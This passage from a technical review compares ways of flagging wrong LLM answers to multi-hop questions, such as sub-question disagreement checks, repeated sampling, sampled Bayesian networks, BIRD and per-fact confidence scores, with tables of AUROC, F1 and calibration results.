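| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 | 81% |

Sub-questions help the six open models by about 10 percentage points and the three frontier models hardly at all. The gains also vary by question set. Qwen2.5-72B improved by 26.8 points on Bamboogle but only 1.2 on HotpotQA.

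Madhwal and colleagues think frontier models have already learned to do the linking on their own. Size may not be the only reason. The direct prompt told the model to give only the answer, on a single line, without showing its reasoning. A model that doesn't reason privately could therefore work in steps only through the sub-questions, whereas GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort and could do so before any answer. The one-call prompt also included a few worked examples that the direct prompt lacked.

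Sub-questions no longer make frontier models more accurate, so Madhwal and colleagues argue that the main reason to use them now is to reveal errors. They support this with a "reliability multiplier", the number of correct direct answers that the sub-questions confirm for each one they contradict. It reaches 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka but is often between 1 and 2 for the smallest models.

Much of that difference comes from how often the two answers agree. On Mintaka, Gemini's answers agree 93% of the time, so even a check that ignored correctness would have a multiplier of 14. AUROC removes this effect, and by that measure disagreement is no better a signal for GPT-5.1 (0.73 on average) than for Llama-3.3-70B (0.79) or Qwen3-8B (0.75). In frontier models, sub-questions are more useful for the disagreement they reveal than for improving accuracy, mainly because they no longer improve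 accuracy.

### How well disagreement finds errors

Madhwal and colleagues compared disagreement with two alternatives that take little compute. The first prompts the model with "Are you sure?" after it has answered and flags the answer if the reply is no. The second uses a prompt that allows the reply "I don't know" and includes 15 examples, four of which give that reply. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six question sets.

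| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Disagreement, one call | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| "Are you sure?" or disagreement (one call) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls made the check slightly worse, which is some evidence against the advice to isolate them. One reason may be that GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B gave more wrong second answers when the sub-questions were isolated, and a wrong second answer can contradict a correct direct answer. However, these questions contained no misleading hints, and isolation helped most on questions with such hints in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

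The last row shows the results of flagging an answer if either signal does. This helps with GPT-5.1, particularly on CRAG, where the AUROC is 0.74 for "Are you sure?", 0.67 for disagreement and 0.81 for the two together. GPT-5.1 often repeats its CRAG mistakes when it works through the sub-questions, but asking "Are you sure?" catches some of them. For the other two models, the combination is worse than disagreement alone because it includes the false alarms from both signals. The extra question takes few tokens, so it is worth trying with a strong model.

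The consequences for a user differ greatly between models. The table shows the one-call check applied to two of the larger question sets. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and agreement rates.

| Model and question set | Accuracy, all answers | Answers accepted | Accuracy, accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, FRAMES | 72% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 54% | 65% | 70% |
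| Llama-3.3-70B, FRAMES | 27% | 26% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MuSiQue | 25% | 26% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 12% | 14% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 12% | 13% | 34% |

Llama's accepted answers are more than twice as accurate as its answers overall, a larger improvement than GPT-5.1's. But even on FRAMES, almost a third of its accepted answers are wrong, so the check can't make a weak model safe to rely on.

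The paper's main results use F1 rather than AUROC. The first section compared two of these F1 scores with the F1 from flagging every answer, and the table makes the same comparison for the one-call check on all six question sets.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B: flag all | Qwen3-8B: check | Llama-3.3-70B: flag all | Llama-3.3-70B: check | GPT-5.1: flag all | GPT-5.1: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
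| Mintaka | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Bamboogle | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| CRAG | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FRAMES | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

For Qwen3-8B, the check beats flagging every answer on only one dataset, where its F1 is 0.01 higher. Its F1 scores of around 0.9 are therefore almost no evidence of whether disagreement finds errors. The results for Llama and GPT-5.1 are more informative, although for both models the check does little or no better than flagging every answer on CRAG and MuSiQue.

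The same problem affects the paper's claim that the check has a higher F1 than "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 comparisons. When most answers are wrong, the method that flags more answers tends to have the higher F1. The conclusion still holds, because the one-call check also has the higher AUROC in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

Some individual results are based on few errors. GPT-5.1, for example, got only 19 Bamboogle questions wrong. The check caught 12 of them and "Are you sure?" caught 7.

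### Comparison with seven samples

Repeated sampling is the most relevant comparison for users deciding how to use extra computation. Madhwal and colleagues asked each question directly seven times and counted how many answers matched the most common one.

They first flagged a question only if no answer appeared at least four times. This rule had very low recall, catching 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue and 2% of Llama-3.3-70B's. The paper concludes that disagreement has four to five times the recall of sampling, but in its example, Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, recall only doubles, from 0.46 to 0.91. The ratio varies widely elsewhere in the same results, from about 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES) to about 12 (GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue), and is higher still for Llama.

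More importantly, the ratio depends on the cut-off of four out of seven. When the researchers tried every cut-off on three of the question sets (Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue), requiring six or seven matching answers gave the best F1. The table compares sampling at its best cut-off with the one-call check, averaged over those three sets.

| Model | Recall: seven samples | Recall: disagreement | AUROC: seven samples | AUROC: disagreement |
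|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

With a sensible cut-off, the advantage in recall shrinks to a factor of 1.6 at most, and for Gemini it reverses. Only Llama shows a large difference in AUROC. The other three differences are 0.03 or less, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Llama seems to repeat many of its wrong answers when asked the same question again but to change them when it works through sub-questions.

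The two signals also differ in scale, since disagreement is either yes or no, while the number of matching answers ranges from one to seven. This can put the yes/no signal at a disadvantage in AUROC, which gives only half credit for ties. In the four-answer example from the first section, the graded scores have an AUROC of 0.75. Converting them to yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5 leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but a cut-off of 0.7 lowers it to 0.5. This possible disadvantage makes Llama's result more impressive and might explain Gemini's small deficit.

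The main practical drawback of the yes/no signal is that users can't adjust it. It catches 32% of GPT-5.1's errors on Mintaka, and a user who needs to catch more has no threshold to raise. With repeated sampling, a user who draws seven answers can require six to match instead of four.

The costs are similar. The table gives averages over models and question sets.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total, relative to a direct answer |
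|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 634 | 199 | 1.00 |
| "Are you sure?" | 2 | 706 | 348 | 1.26 |
| Disagreement, one call | 4 | 4,197 | 505 | 5.64 |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 6.4 | 4,374 | 538 | 5.89 |
| Seven samples | 8 | 4,610 | 810 | 6.51 |

The "one call" version takes four calls in total, presumably because it also needs calls to answer directly, write the sub-questions and compare the results. Most of its tokens are input, which providers usually charge less for. If an output token cost five times as much as an input token, the one-call check would cost 4.1 times as much as a direct answer, and seven samples would cost 5.3 times as much. Del and colleagues' results suggest that two samples combined with stated confidence might do as well as seven samples for much less money, but Madhwal and colleagues did not test that combination.

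### The advantage of checked sub-questions

The comparison with sampling slightly favored the disagreement method, because a person had checked every decomposition it used. This meant a disagreement could not come from a badly divided question. A real user would have to rely on sub-questions written by a model.

Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write its own decompositions and inspected 120 of them, 20 from each set. They judged 103 (85.8%) valid. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 91%. They did not rerun the check with these decompositions, so the effect on error detection has to be estimated.

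Suppose a fraction v of decompositions is valid, and that an invalid one is equally likely to cause a disagreement whether the direct answer is right or wrong. Then it carries no information, and its AUROC is 0.5. If invalid decompositions are also equally common for right and wrong answers, the overall figure is

AUROC with model-written sub-questions = v × (AUROC with checked ones) + (1 − v) × 0.5

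With v = 0.858, Llama-3.3-70B's AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.77, still far above the 0.65 for seven samples. Qwen3-32B falls from 0.78 to 0.74 and Qwen3-8B from 0.74 to 0.71, both just below sampling. Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from 0.73 to 0.70, though it would probably write better sub-questions than Qwen2.5-72B. The estimate may be too pessimistic if models write bad decompositions mainly for questions they also answer wrongly, because most of the answers flagged due to a bad decomposition would then be wrong anyway.

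Yang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because a model, InternVL, wrote all of their sub-questions and the check still did better than paraphrasing. Varying how randomly InternVL wrote them made little difference. However, InternVL was the strongest of their three models, so the two weaker ones had help from a model that was better at writing sub-questions.

### A graded version of the check

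Bottman and colleagues tested the same idea with a graded score. They call it operadic consistency, after operads, which mathematicians use to describe how operations plug into one another. They tested only two-hop questions, so each check takes three calls, one for the direct answer and one for each sub-question. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the score is the word overlap between the two final answers, from 0 to 1. On StrategyQA, where answers are yes or no, the score is still binary.

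The experiments used human-written decompositions and twelve models without extended reasoning. The table shows how well each signal alone predicts whether the direct answer is correct, measured by pseudo-R². A value of 0 means the signal doesn't help, and higher values mean better prediction.

| Signal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct against decomposed (3 calls) | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.089 |
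| Agreement, ten samples with written reasoning | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Agreement, ten samples without reasoning | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.152 |

The check uses three model calls and performs better than ten samples on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It does about as well as sampling without reasoning on StrategyQA, and clearly worse on DROP, whose questions often need counting or arithmetic.

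Adding the check to agreement among three samples with reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.092 on HotpotQA, 0.153 on MuSiQue, 0.164 on StrategyQA and 0.117 on DROP. The gains were smaller but still positive with ten samples.

Two features of the design inflate these gains. First, the paper treats the three-sample comparison as equal because the check and the samples take three calls each, but the combination takes six. A fairer comparison would use six samples. Second, the baseline rates a somewhat different answer from the one being scored, because the samples reasoned step by step while the direct answer was short and came without reasoning. If all the samples agree on the right answer and the direct answer is wrong, the wrong answer still gets the highest possible confidence score. On StrategyQA, where the reported gain is largest, sampling without reasoning predicts correctness about twice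 as well as sampling with it, so the mismatch probably matters there.

The check seems to work because it compares the direct answer with the one built from sub-answers, not just because it picks out questions that make the model unstable on the second sub-question. If instability were the whole explanation, sampling that sub-question would work just as well. Bottman and colleagues sampled it ten times and found that agreement among those answers added nothing useful once they had accounted for the check and ordinary sampling.

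They also tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, using sub-questions taken from each model's written reasoning, so no person had to supply them. Agreement among three samples was the better single signal, with a pseudo-R² of 0.174 against 0.128 for the check. Combining the two gave 0.226. The table shows how much the check added to the AUROC of sampling.

| Samples | StrategyQA | MuSiQue | DROP | GSM8K |
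|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | +0.050 | +0.052 | +0.071 | +0.134 |
| Ten | +0.012 | +0.023 | +0.035 | +0.054 |

With ten samples, the gains on StrategyQA and DROP are small enough to be due to chance. The check was also weaker for these models because it took the first sub-answer from the model's reasoning and asked only the second sub-question again. If that sub-answer is wrong, and the direct answer relied on the same wrong step, the two answers may agree despite the mistake.

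These results fit those of Madhwal and colleagues, who found that sampling did slightly better than the sub-question check for Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, and much worse for Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model. For models that reason before answering, the evidence favors sampling first and adding the check if the budget allows. For other models, the check is often the better single signal, provided the sub-questions are good.

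### Comparing the two answers

The comparison can go wrong even if both answers are right, because strict matching of wording partly measures how a model formats its answers. On DROP, Bottman and colleagues measured how closely models' average consistency tracked their accuracy. The correlation was 0.86 when the scoring treated "five" and "5" as equal, 0.67 when it used word overlap alone, and 0.37 with the dataset's official scoring, which they also used to measure accuracy.

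Madhwal and colleagues used the same model to judge correctness and to compare the two answers, with a 5% tolerance for numbers in both tasks. The model also accepted an incomplete list as a match for a fuller one unless the question asked for all the items or a specific number of them. These rules suit trivia questions, but a user who needs exact quantities would want stricter ones.

Some mismatches come from flawed sub-questions. One MuSiQue question asks what mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek sculptor, is part of. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "Greek mythology". The sub-questions in the dataset ask where he was born and then what that city is "a part of", without mentioning mythology. The model named the city, Sicyon, and then the region of Corinthia, so the check flagged a correct answer. Reading the sub-answers whenever the check flags an answer would quickly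 reveal this kind of false alarm.

When a question has three or more hops, users can also locate a disagreement more precisely. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, define consistency as agreement across all the ways of partly merging the sub-questions. For a three-hop question, this means also asking the first two hops as one question, or the last two. If the answer changes only when the first two hops are merged, the model probably has trouble linking them. The published experiments cover only two-hop questions, where the only possible merge produces the whole question, so nobody yet knows whether the extra model calls are worthwhile.

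## Combining the sub-answers' confidence into one score

Comparing a direct answer with one built from sub-answers usually shows only whether the two agree. But each sub-answer can have its own confidence score, from repeated sampling, token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. Combining these scores gives a graded number, so a user can choose a threshold, and the separate scores show which step is weakest. Several ways of combining the scores seem reasonable but give different results.

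### Four rules on one two-hop question

Suppose a model answers the first hop with A (probability 0.7) or B (0.3). The probability that it then answers the second hop with Y is 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B. Four rules for combining these probabilities give four different scores for Y.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product along the likeliest path | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Sum over all paths | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.59 |
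| Minimum along the likeliest path | smaller of 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Average along the likeliest path | (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.75 |

If the inputs are good probabilities, the product is the chance that both A and Y are right. The sum is the chance that Y is right, whether or not A is. For a larger dependency graph, the sum is

P(final answer y) = sum, over all sets of sub-answers that lead to y, of the product of P(each answer | the answers it needs)

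The final answer counts as one of the answers in that product.

The two rules can produce different final answers. Suppose a question asks for the home country of a play's author. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to an English writer and 0.3 to each of two Irish writers, and it gives each writer's correct home country a probability of 1. Using only the likeliest path selects England, with a score of 0.4, but adding the paths that lead to the same country selects Ireland, with a score of 0.6.

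The average can hide a weak step. Four steps scored 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2 average 0.79, although the chance that all four are right is only about 0.19. The minimum reflects the weak step, but both the minimum and the average depend on how finely the question is divided. If a step scored 0.81 is split into two steps scored 0.9, the product for those steps stays at 0.81, while their minimum and average rise to 0.9. The minimum and the average may still rank answers well, particularly among questions with the same number of steps, but there is little reason to read their values as probabilities.

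### When steps fail together

Multiplying the steps' overall success rates assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Suppose there are 100 questions with five steps each, and each step is right on 90 of the questions. If the failures are independent, all five steps are right on about 59 questions, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If every step fails on the same ten questions, all five are right on 90. If no two steps fail on the same question, 50 questions have a failure, so all five steps are right on only 50. The chance that the whole chain is right can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, even though we know each step's success rate exactly.

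For k steps with success rates p₁ to pₖ, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

The minimum rule always gives the highest combined confidence that the separate scores allow. This value is correct only if the other steps never fail on a question where the weakest step succeeds. With ten steps at 0.9, the combined confidence can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

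Multiplying the scores doesn't require the steps to be independent if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps were right. Filling earlier answers into later sub-questions brings the scores closer to these conditional probabilities, but perhaps not all the way. For example, a model that gets the first step of a question about an obscure composer right probably knows something about the composer, which should raise confidence in the second step. A score from a separate call doesn't reflect this, so the product would be too low.

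Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes the product too high. If a model scores each of four steps at 0.95 when the true rate is 0.9, and the failures are independent, the product is 0.81 instead of 0.66. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, describe the same problem in people's estimates of quantities, where two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. The two effects can partly cancel, but a user can only learn which is larger by testing the combined score on questions with known answers.

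### What splitting a judgment does for people

Decision analysts studied how to combine probability judgments long before language models existed. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived an expression for the random error in a probability built from component judgments and compared it with the error of a direct judgment. In *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, Andradóttir and Bier (1998) modeled how the events used to split an estimate affect the precision of the result.

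A calculation on the two-hop example shows why that choice matters. Suppose the three judgments (0.7, 0.8 and 0.1) have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For small errors, the standard deviation of the sum over paths is about

0.1 × √[(0.8 − 0.1)² + 0.7² + 0.3²] = 0.10

This is no better than a direct judgment with an error of 0.1. If the second-hop probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the error would be 0.08. Splitting the judgment reduces random error most when the final answer hardly depends on the first step. Multi-hop questions are close to the worst case because their final answer usually depends heavily on the first step.

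People benefit from splitting some judgments. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students judged 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event. The combined judgments were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper attributes this to less random error and fewer overly extreme probabilities. Reducing extreme probabilities could matter for language models, which often state extreme confidence.

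MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions under which decomposition should help: the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't have a strong positive correlation. They tested people's estimates of ten quantities. For the number of car accidents per year, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93 and decomposed ones by 1.9. Decomposition helped on five of the six problems with very large numbers, but made estimates worse on three of the other four. For annual immigration from Argentina to the United States, the typical error grew from a factor of 4.9 to 47. People's estimates of the parts varied as much as their direct estimates of the total, so splitting the problem had not made it easier.

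*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for tests of multiplying a chain of probabilities in forecasting and finds only weak evidence for the practice. It also cites several writers who argue that multiplying reliably underestimates the chance of an event. We would expect this if the steps tend to succeed together and the forecaster multiplies each step's overall probability, rather than its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded.

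### A Bayesian network built from samples

Liu, Fu and Wu also measured whether a dependency graph improves the confidence score. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the 2,417 MuSiQue questions with their paragraphs. For the methods that use a graph, they also supplied the reference sub-questions and arrows.

Their main method is a sampled Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a dependency graph in which each node has a table of probabilities for its possible answers, given the answers it depends on. They fill in the tables by sampling:

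1. Ask each sub-question that needs no earlier answer ten times. Group matching answers and use each group's share as its probability.
2. Put each distinct answer into the sub-question that needs it, and ask that one ten times as well. If a sub-question needs two earlier answers, do this for every combination.
3. Continue to the final question.
4. Multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths that end in the same answer.

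In the two-hop example, seven of ten samples for the first sub-question would give A and three would give B. Ten more samples following A would give Y eight times, and ten following B would give Y once. The score for Y would therefore be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, using 30 samples in total.

Every prompt in this experiment also included the original question, so the sub-questions were not isolated. The prompts for later steps told the model to treat earlier answers as given, even if the paragraphs contradicted them.

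The table compares this network with six other methods. All except the single stated confidence use ten samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

| Method | Exactly right | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, short answers | 46.2% | 0.718 | 0.325 | 0.319 |
| Agreement, written reasoning | 57.2% | 0.766 | 0.161 | 0.220 |
| Agreement, sub-questions in the prompt | 55.0% | 0.770 | 0.234 | 0.247 |
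| Agreement, sub-questions and arrows in the prompt | 56.2% | 0.764 | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| Stated confidence, written reasoning | 48.7% | 0.686 | 0.271 | 0.297 |
| Verbalized graphical model (adapted) | 43.9% | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| Sampled Bayesian network | 56.8% | 0.795 | 0.206 | 0.225 |

The network ranks its answers better than agreement among samples with reasoning, and the difference of 0.029 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). However, it is worse calibrated (ECE of 0.206 against 0.161). The practical gain is modest. When a user keeps the most confident 30% of answers, 84.7% are right with the network and 83.9% with sampled reasoning. When the user keeps half, the gap is 2.4 percentage points.

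Putting the sub-questions in the prompt gives about the same AUROC as written reasoning, and adding the arrows doesn't help. With or without the arrows, this does much better than sampling short answers. The prompts asked only for a brief answer to each sub-question, so listing the sub-questions seems to be a fair substitute for written reasoning, but not an improvement on it.

The network also used many more samples, an average of 41 per question compared with ten. Agreement usually ranks answers better with more samples, so 41 samples with reasoning might have narrowed the gap, but Liu, Fu and Wu did not test this. The difference in computation is harder to judge. The sub-answers are short, which saves output tokens, but the paragraphs have to be included in an average of 4.1 calls per question instead of one. One question took 54 calls, because each new answer to an early step requires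 another round of sampling at the next step.

Much of the poor calibration comes from using only ten samples per table row. If all ten agree, the estimated probability is 1, which is rarely justified. Liu, Fu and Wu tried adding 1 to the count of every answer seen at a step. With three distinct answers at that step, ten matching samples then give a probability of 11/13, or 0.85. This lowered the ECE from 0.206 to 0.147 and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.207, while AUROC fell only to 0.790. The corrected network is better calibrated than uncorrected sampled reasoning, but a fair comparison would correct both.

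### Where the advantage disappears

The network's advantage depends on the number of hops.

| Hops | Questions | Exactly right, reasoning | Exactly right, network | AUROC, reasoning | AUROC, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,252 | 61.1% | 60.8% | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| 3 | 760 | 54.7% | 59.2% | 0.770 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 405 | 50.4% | 39.3% | 0.780 | 0.752 |

At four hops the network uses about 80 samples per question and still gives far fewer right answers. The drop in answer quality is much larger than chance would explain, but the difference in AUROC could be due to chance. Liu, Fu and Wu think that wrong intermediate answers spread through the later steps. The prompt probably makes this worse, because it includes an instruction to accept earlier answers even when the paragraphs contradict them. A model that reasons through the whole question at once can still drop a bad early guess. Listing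 the sub-questions in the prompt gave the highest AUROC at four hops, 0.814, which further weakens the case for the network on long questions.

The gain doesn't carry over to the other model, Qwen3-32B, or to the other question set, a sample of 498 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Model and question set | AUROC, reasoning | AUROC, network | ECE, reasoning | ECE, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MuSiQue | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.161 | 0.206 |
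| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.176 | 0.311 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.076 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.723 | 0.611 | 0.118 | 0.152 |

The network ranks answers better in only one of the four cases and is worse calibrated in all four. Both models received the reference arrows, so Qwen3-32B's skill at drawing arrows could not help it here. Its weaker sub-answers probably mattered more.

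All these results use reference graphs. To test the effect of wrong arrows, Liu, Fu and Wu kept the reference sub-questions but replaced the arrows between them with ones generated by Llama-3.1-70B. They discarded the 3.7% of the model's graphs that were structurally invalid, then compared the two sets of arrows on the 446 questions where the model's graph differed from the reference.

| | Network, reference arrows | Network, model's arrows | In the prompt, reference arrows | In the prompt, model's arrows |
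|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.620 |
| AUROC | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| ECE | 0.283 | 0.300 | 0.324 | 0.313 |

Wrong arrows make the network's answers worse but hardly affect those of a model that only reads the arrows in its prompt. In ranking, however, the prompt version lost slightly more. Averaged over all the questions with valid graphs, the network's loss in word overlap is about 0.011. That is as large as its whole advantage over sampled reasoning with reference graphs (0.691 against 0.680), which was itself within the range of chance. Replacing the sub-questions as well would probably increase the loss, since they are harder for models to write than arrows, but the experiment did not test this.

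The network is more clearly useful for finding the step that failed. Its confidence in the sub-answers separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.744. When the final answer was wrong, the error began at the step with the lowest confidence 70% of the time. Guessing would also do fairly well, because most questions have only two or three steps.

The network and sampled reasoning also make different mistakes. On 10.5% of the questions only the network is right, and on 11.0% only sampled reasoning is. When only the network is right, its median confidence is 0.84, compared with 0.60 for sampled reasoning. When only sampled reasoning is right, its median confidence is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the network. Choosing the more confident of the two answers might therefore beat either method alone. Liu, Fu and Wu suggest combining the two kinds of signal as a next step.

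### Evidence for a decision: BIRD

In a chain of hops, every step must be right, so each extra step lowers the score. Other questions depend on factors that can offset each other. Whether a town should build a charging station at a certain site depends on traffic, accessibility and other factors, and a good answer on one can make up for a bad answer on another. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for decisions like this, with two possible outcomes and incomplete information.

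1. The model describes situations that would make each outcome more likely, then condenses the descriptions into factors with a few possible values. It drops any factor that favors neither outcome, such as the color of a vehicle.
2. The researchers draw 128 random combinations with a value for every factor. For each one, the model picks one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which they convert into probabilities between 0% and 100%.
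3. An optimization procedure finds a probability for each factor value, so that the combined probabilities come as close as possible to the model's coarse judgments.
4. For a real case, the model decides which factor values the description implies. The method averages over the possible values of the other factors.

If pⱼ is the probability of an outcome given only factor j, the combined probability is

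P = ∏pⱼ / [∏pⱼ + ∏(1 − pⱼ)]

where ∏ means the product over all factors. Two factors that each support the outcome at 0.75 give 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.90. Multiplying them as if they were hops would give 0.56. The right rule therefore depends on whether the sub-answers are steps that must all be right or separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. If one factor is known and the other is equally likely to support the outcome at 0.75 or oppose it at 0.25, the score is the average of 0.90 and 0.50, or 0.70.

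The formula assumes that the two outcomes start out equally likely and that the factors are independent given the context. If the model writes the same consideration twice in different words, the formula counts it twice and returns 0.90 instead of the correct 0.75. Asking for factors that cover different aspects reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgments on 30% more cases than probabilities stated directly by language models. BIRD can also distinguish cases that a model rates the same when asked directly, such as two pairs of sites in their charging-station example that OpenAI's o1 model gave the same probabilities. Its main limitation for checking answers is that it handles only two outcomes, so it could fit a yes/no question but not one that asks for a name or a date.

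### Asking the model to state every probability

In *BayesAgent*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that also works with many possible answers. They call it verbalized probabilistic graphical modeling because the language model describes the network and its probabilities in words, instead of the user estimating them from data.

The model first lists a few latent variables and specifies which depend on which. Latent variables are unobserved conditions that affect the answer, such as whether a search result is relevant. For each new question, the model assigns a probability to every latent variable and then to the answer. Repeating this several times and averaging the answer's probabilities gives the confidence score.

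An extended version also uses how often each answer appears. If answer k appears nₖ times in n samples and the model's stated probability for it is pₖ, then

Score = (nₖ + λpₖ) / (n + λ)

The constant λ sets how much weight the stated probability gets. If six of ten samples agree and the stated probability is 0.9, the score is 0.65 with λ = 2 and 0.75 with λ = 10. When λ equals the number of samples, the formula is the average of the agreement share and the stated probability. This closely resembles the combined score of Del and colleagues, but Huang and colleagues fit λ on questions with known answers. They report better calibration on tasks such as science questions that draw on web searches and image captions.

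Liu, Fu and Wu's adaptation did badly on multi-hop questions. They fixed three latent variables in advance: whether the paragraphs contain enough evidence, whether the model can ignore the irrelevant ones, and whether the evidence links into a valid chain. The model stated a probability for each variable, then for its answer. The score was the average of the answer probabilities over the samples that gave the most common answer.

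Its AUROC on MuSiQue was 0.622 with ten samples, below the 0.686 from a single ordinary stated confidence. For Qwen3-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA it was 0.463, worse than guessing. The adaptation doesn't test the full method, because it leaves out the formula that mixes in the agreement share and doesn't let the model choose the latent variables. But the results suggest that asking a model for more probabilities isn't enough to make the final one informative.

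### Confidence in individual facts

Sometimes the answer is right but the facts behind it are wrong. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) calls this spurious correctness. In one of its examples, the question is whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa was first to direct a film that won an Academy Award. The model correctly answers Kurosawa but dates his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. Earlier research found such cases in 31% of instances from JEMHopQA, a set of Japanese multi-hop questions.

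Ishii and colleagues have the model write its evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "Kurosawa, first Academy Award, 1980", and score each triplet separately. In the example, the triplet about Tarantino gets 0.9, the one about Kurosawa, which is wrong, gets 0.3, and the answer gets 0.8.

Multiplying the two triplet scores gives 0.27, a reasonable warning that some of the evidence is wrong. It is a poor estimate of whether the answer is right, because any year before Tarantino's first award leads to the same answer. A user who needs only the name can rely on the answer's score or on a sum over the possible dates, but one who plans to quote the dates needs the separate triplet scores.

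Ishii and colleagues tested several ways of scoring triplets on 1,000 JEMHopQA questions. One method draws ten samples, keeps the most common set of triplets and scores each triplet by the share of samples that contain it. The table gives the ECE for three models.

| Score | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence for all the evidence | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |
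| Stated confidence for each triplet | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Share of samples with the triplet | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Token probability of the triplet | 0.095 | – | – |

The calibration gains came from using sampling or token probabilities instead of stated confidence. The paper attributes them to finer scoring, but asking for a stated confidence in each triplet made almost no difference for two of the models and was slightly worse for the third. The advantage over stated confidence can also disappear after recalibration. With temperature scaling, GPT-4.1-mini's single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.064, compared with 0.139 for sampling.

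Finer scores are more useful for locating errors, which a single score for all the evidence can't do. In Ishii and colleagues' best reported case, triplet scores identified spuriously correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84.

### Choosing among answers built from different sub-questions

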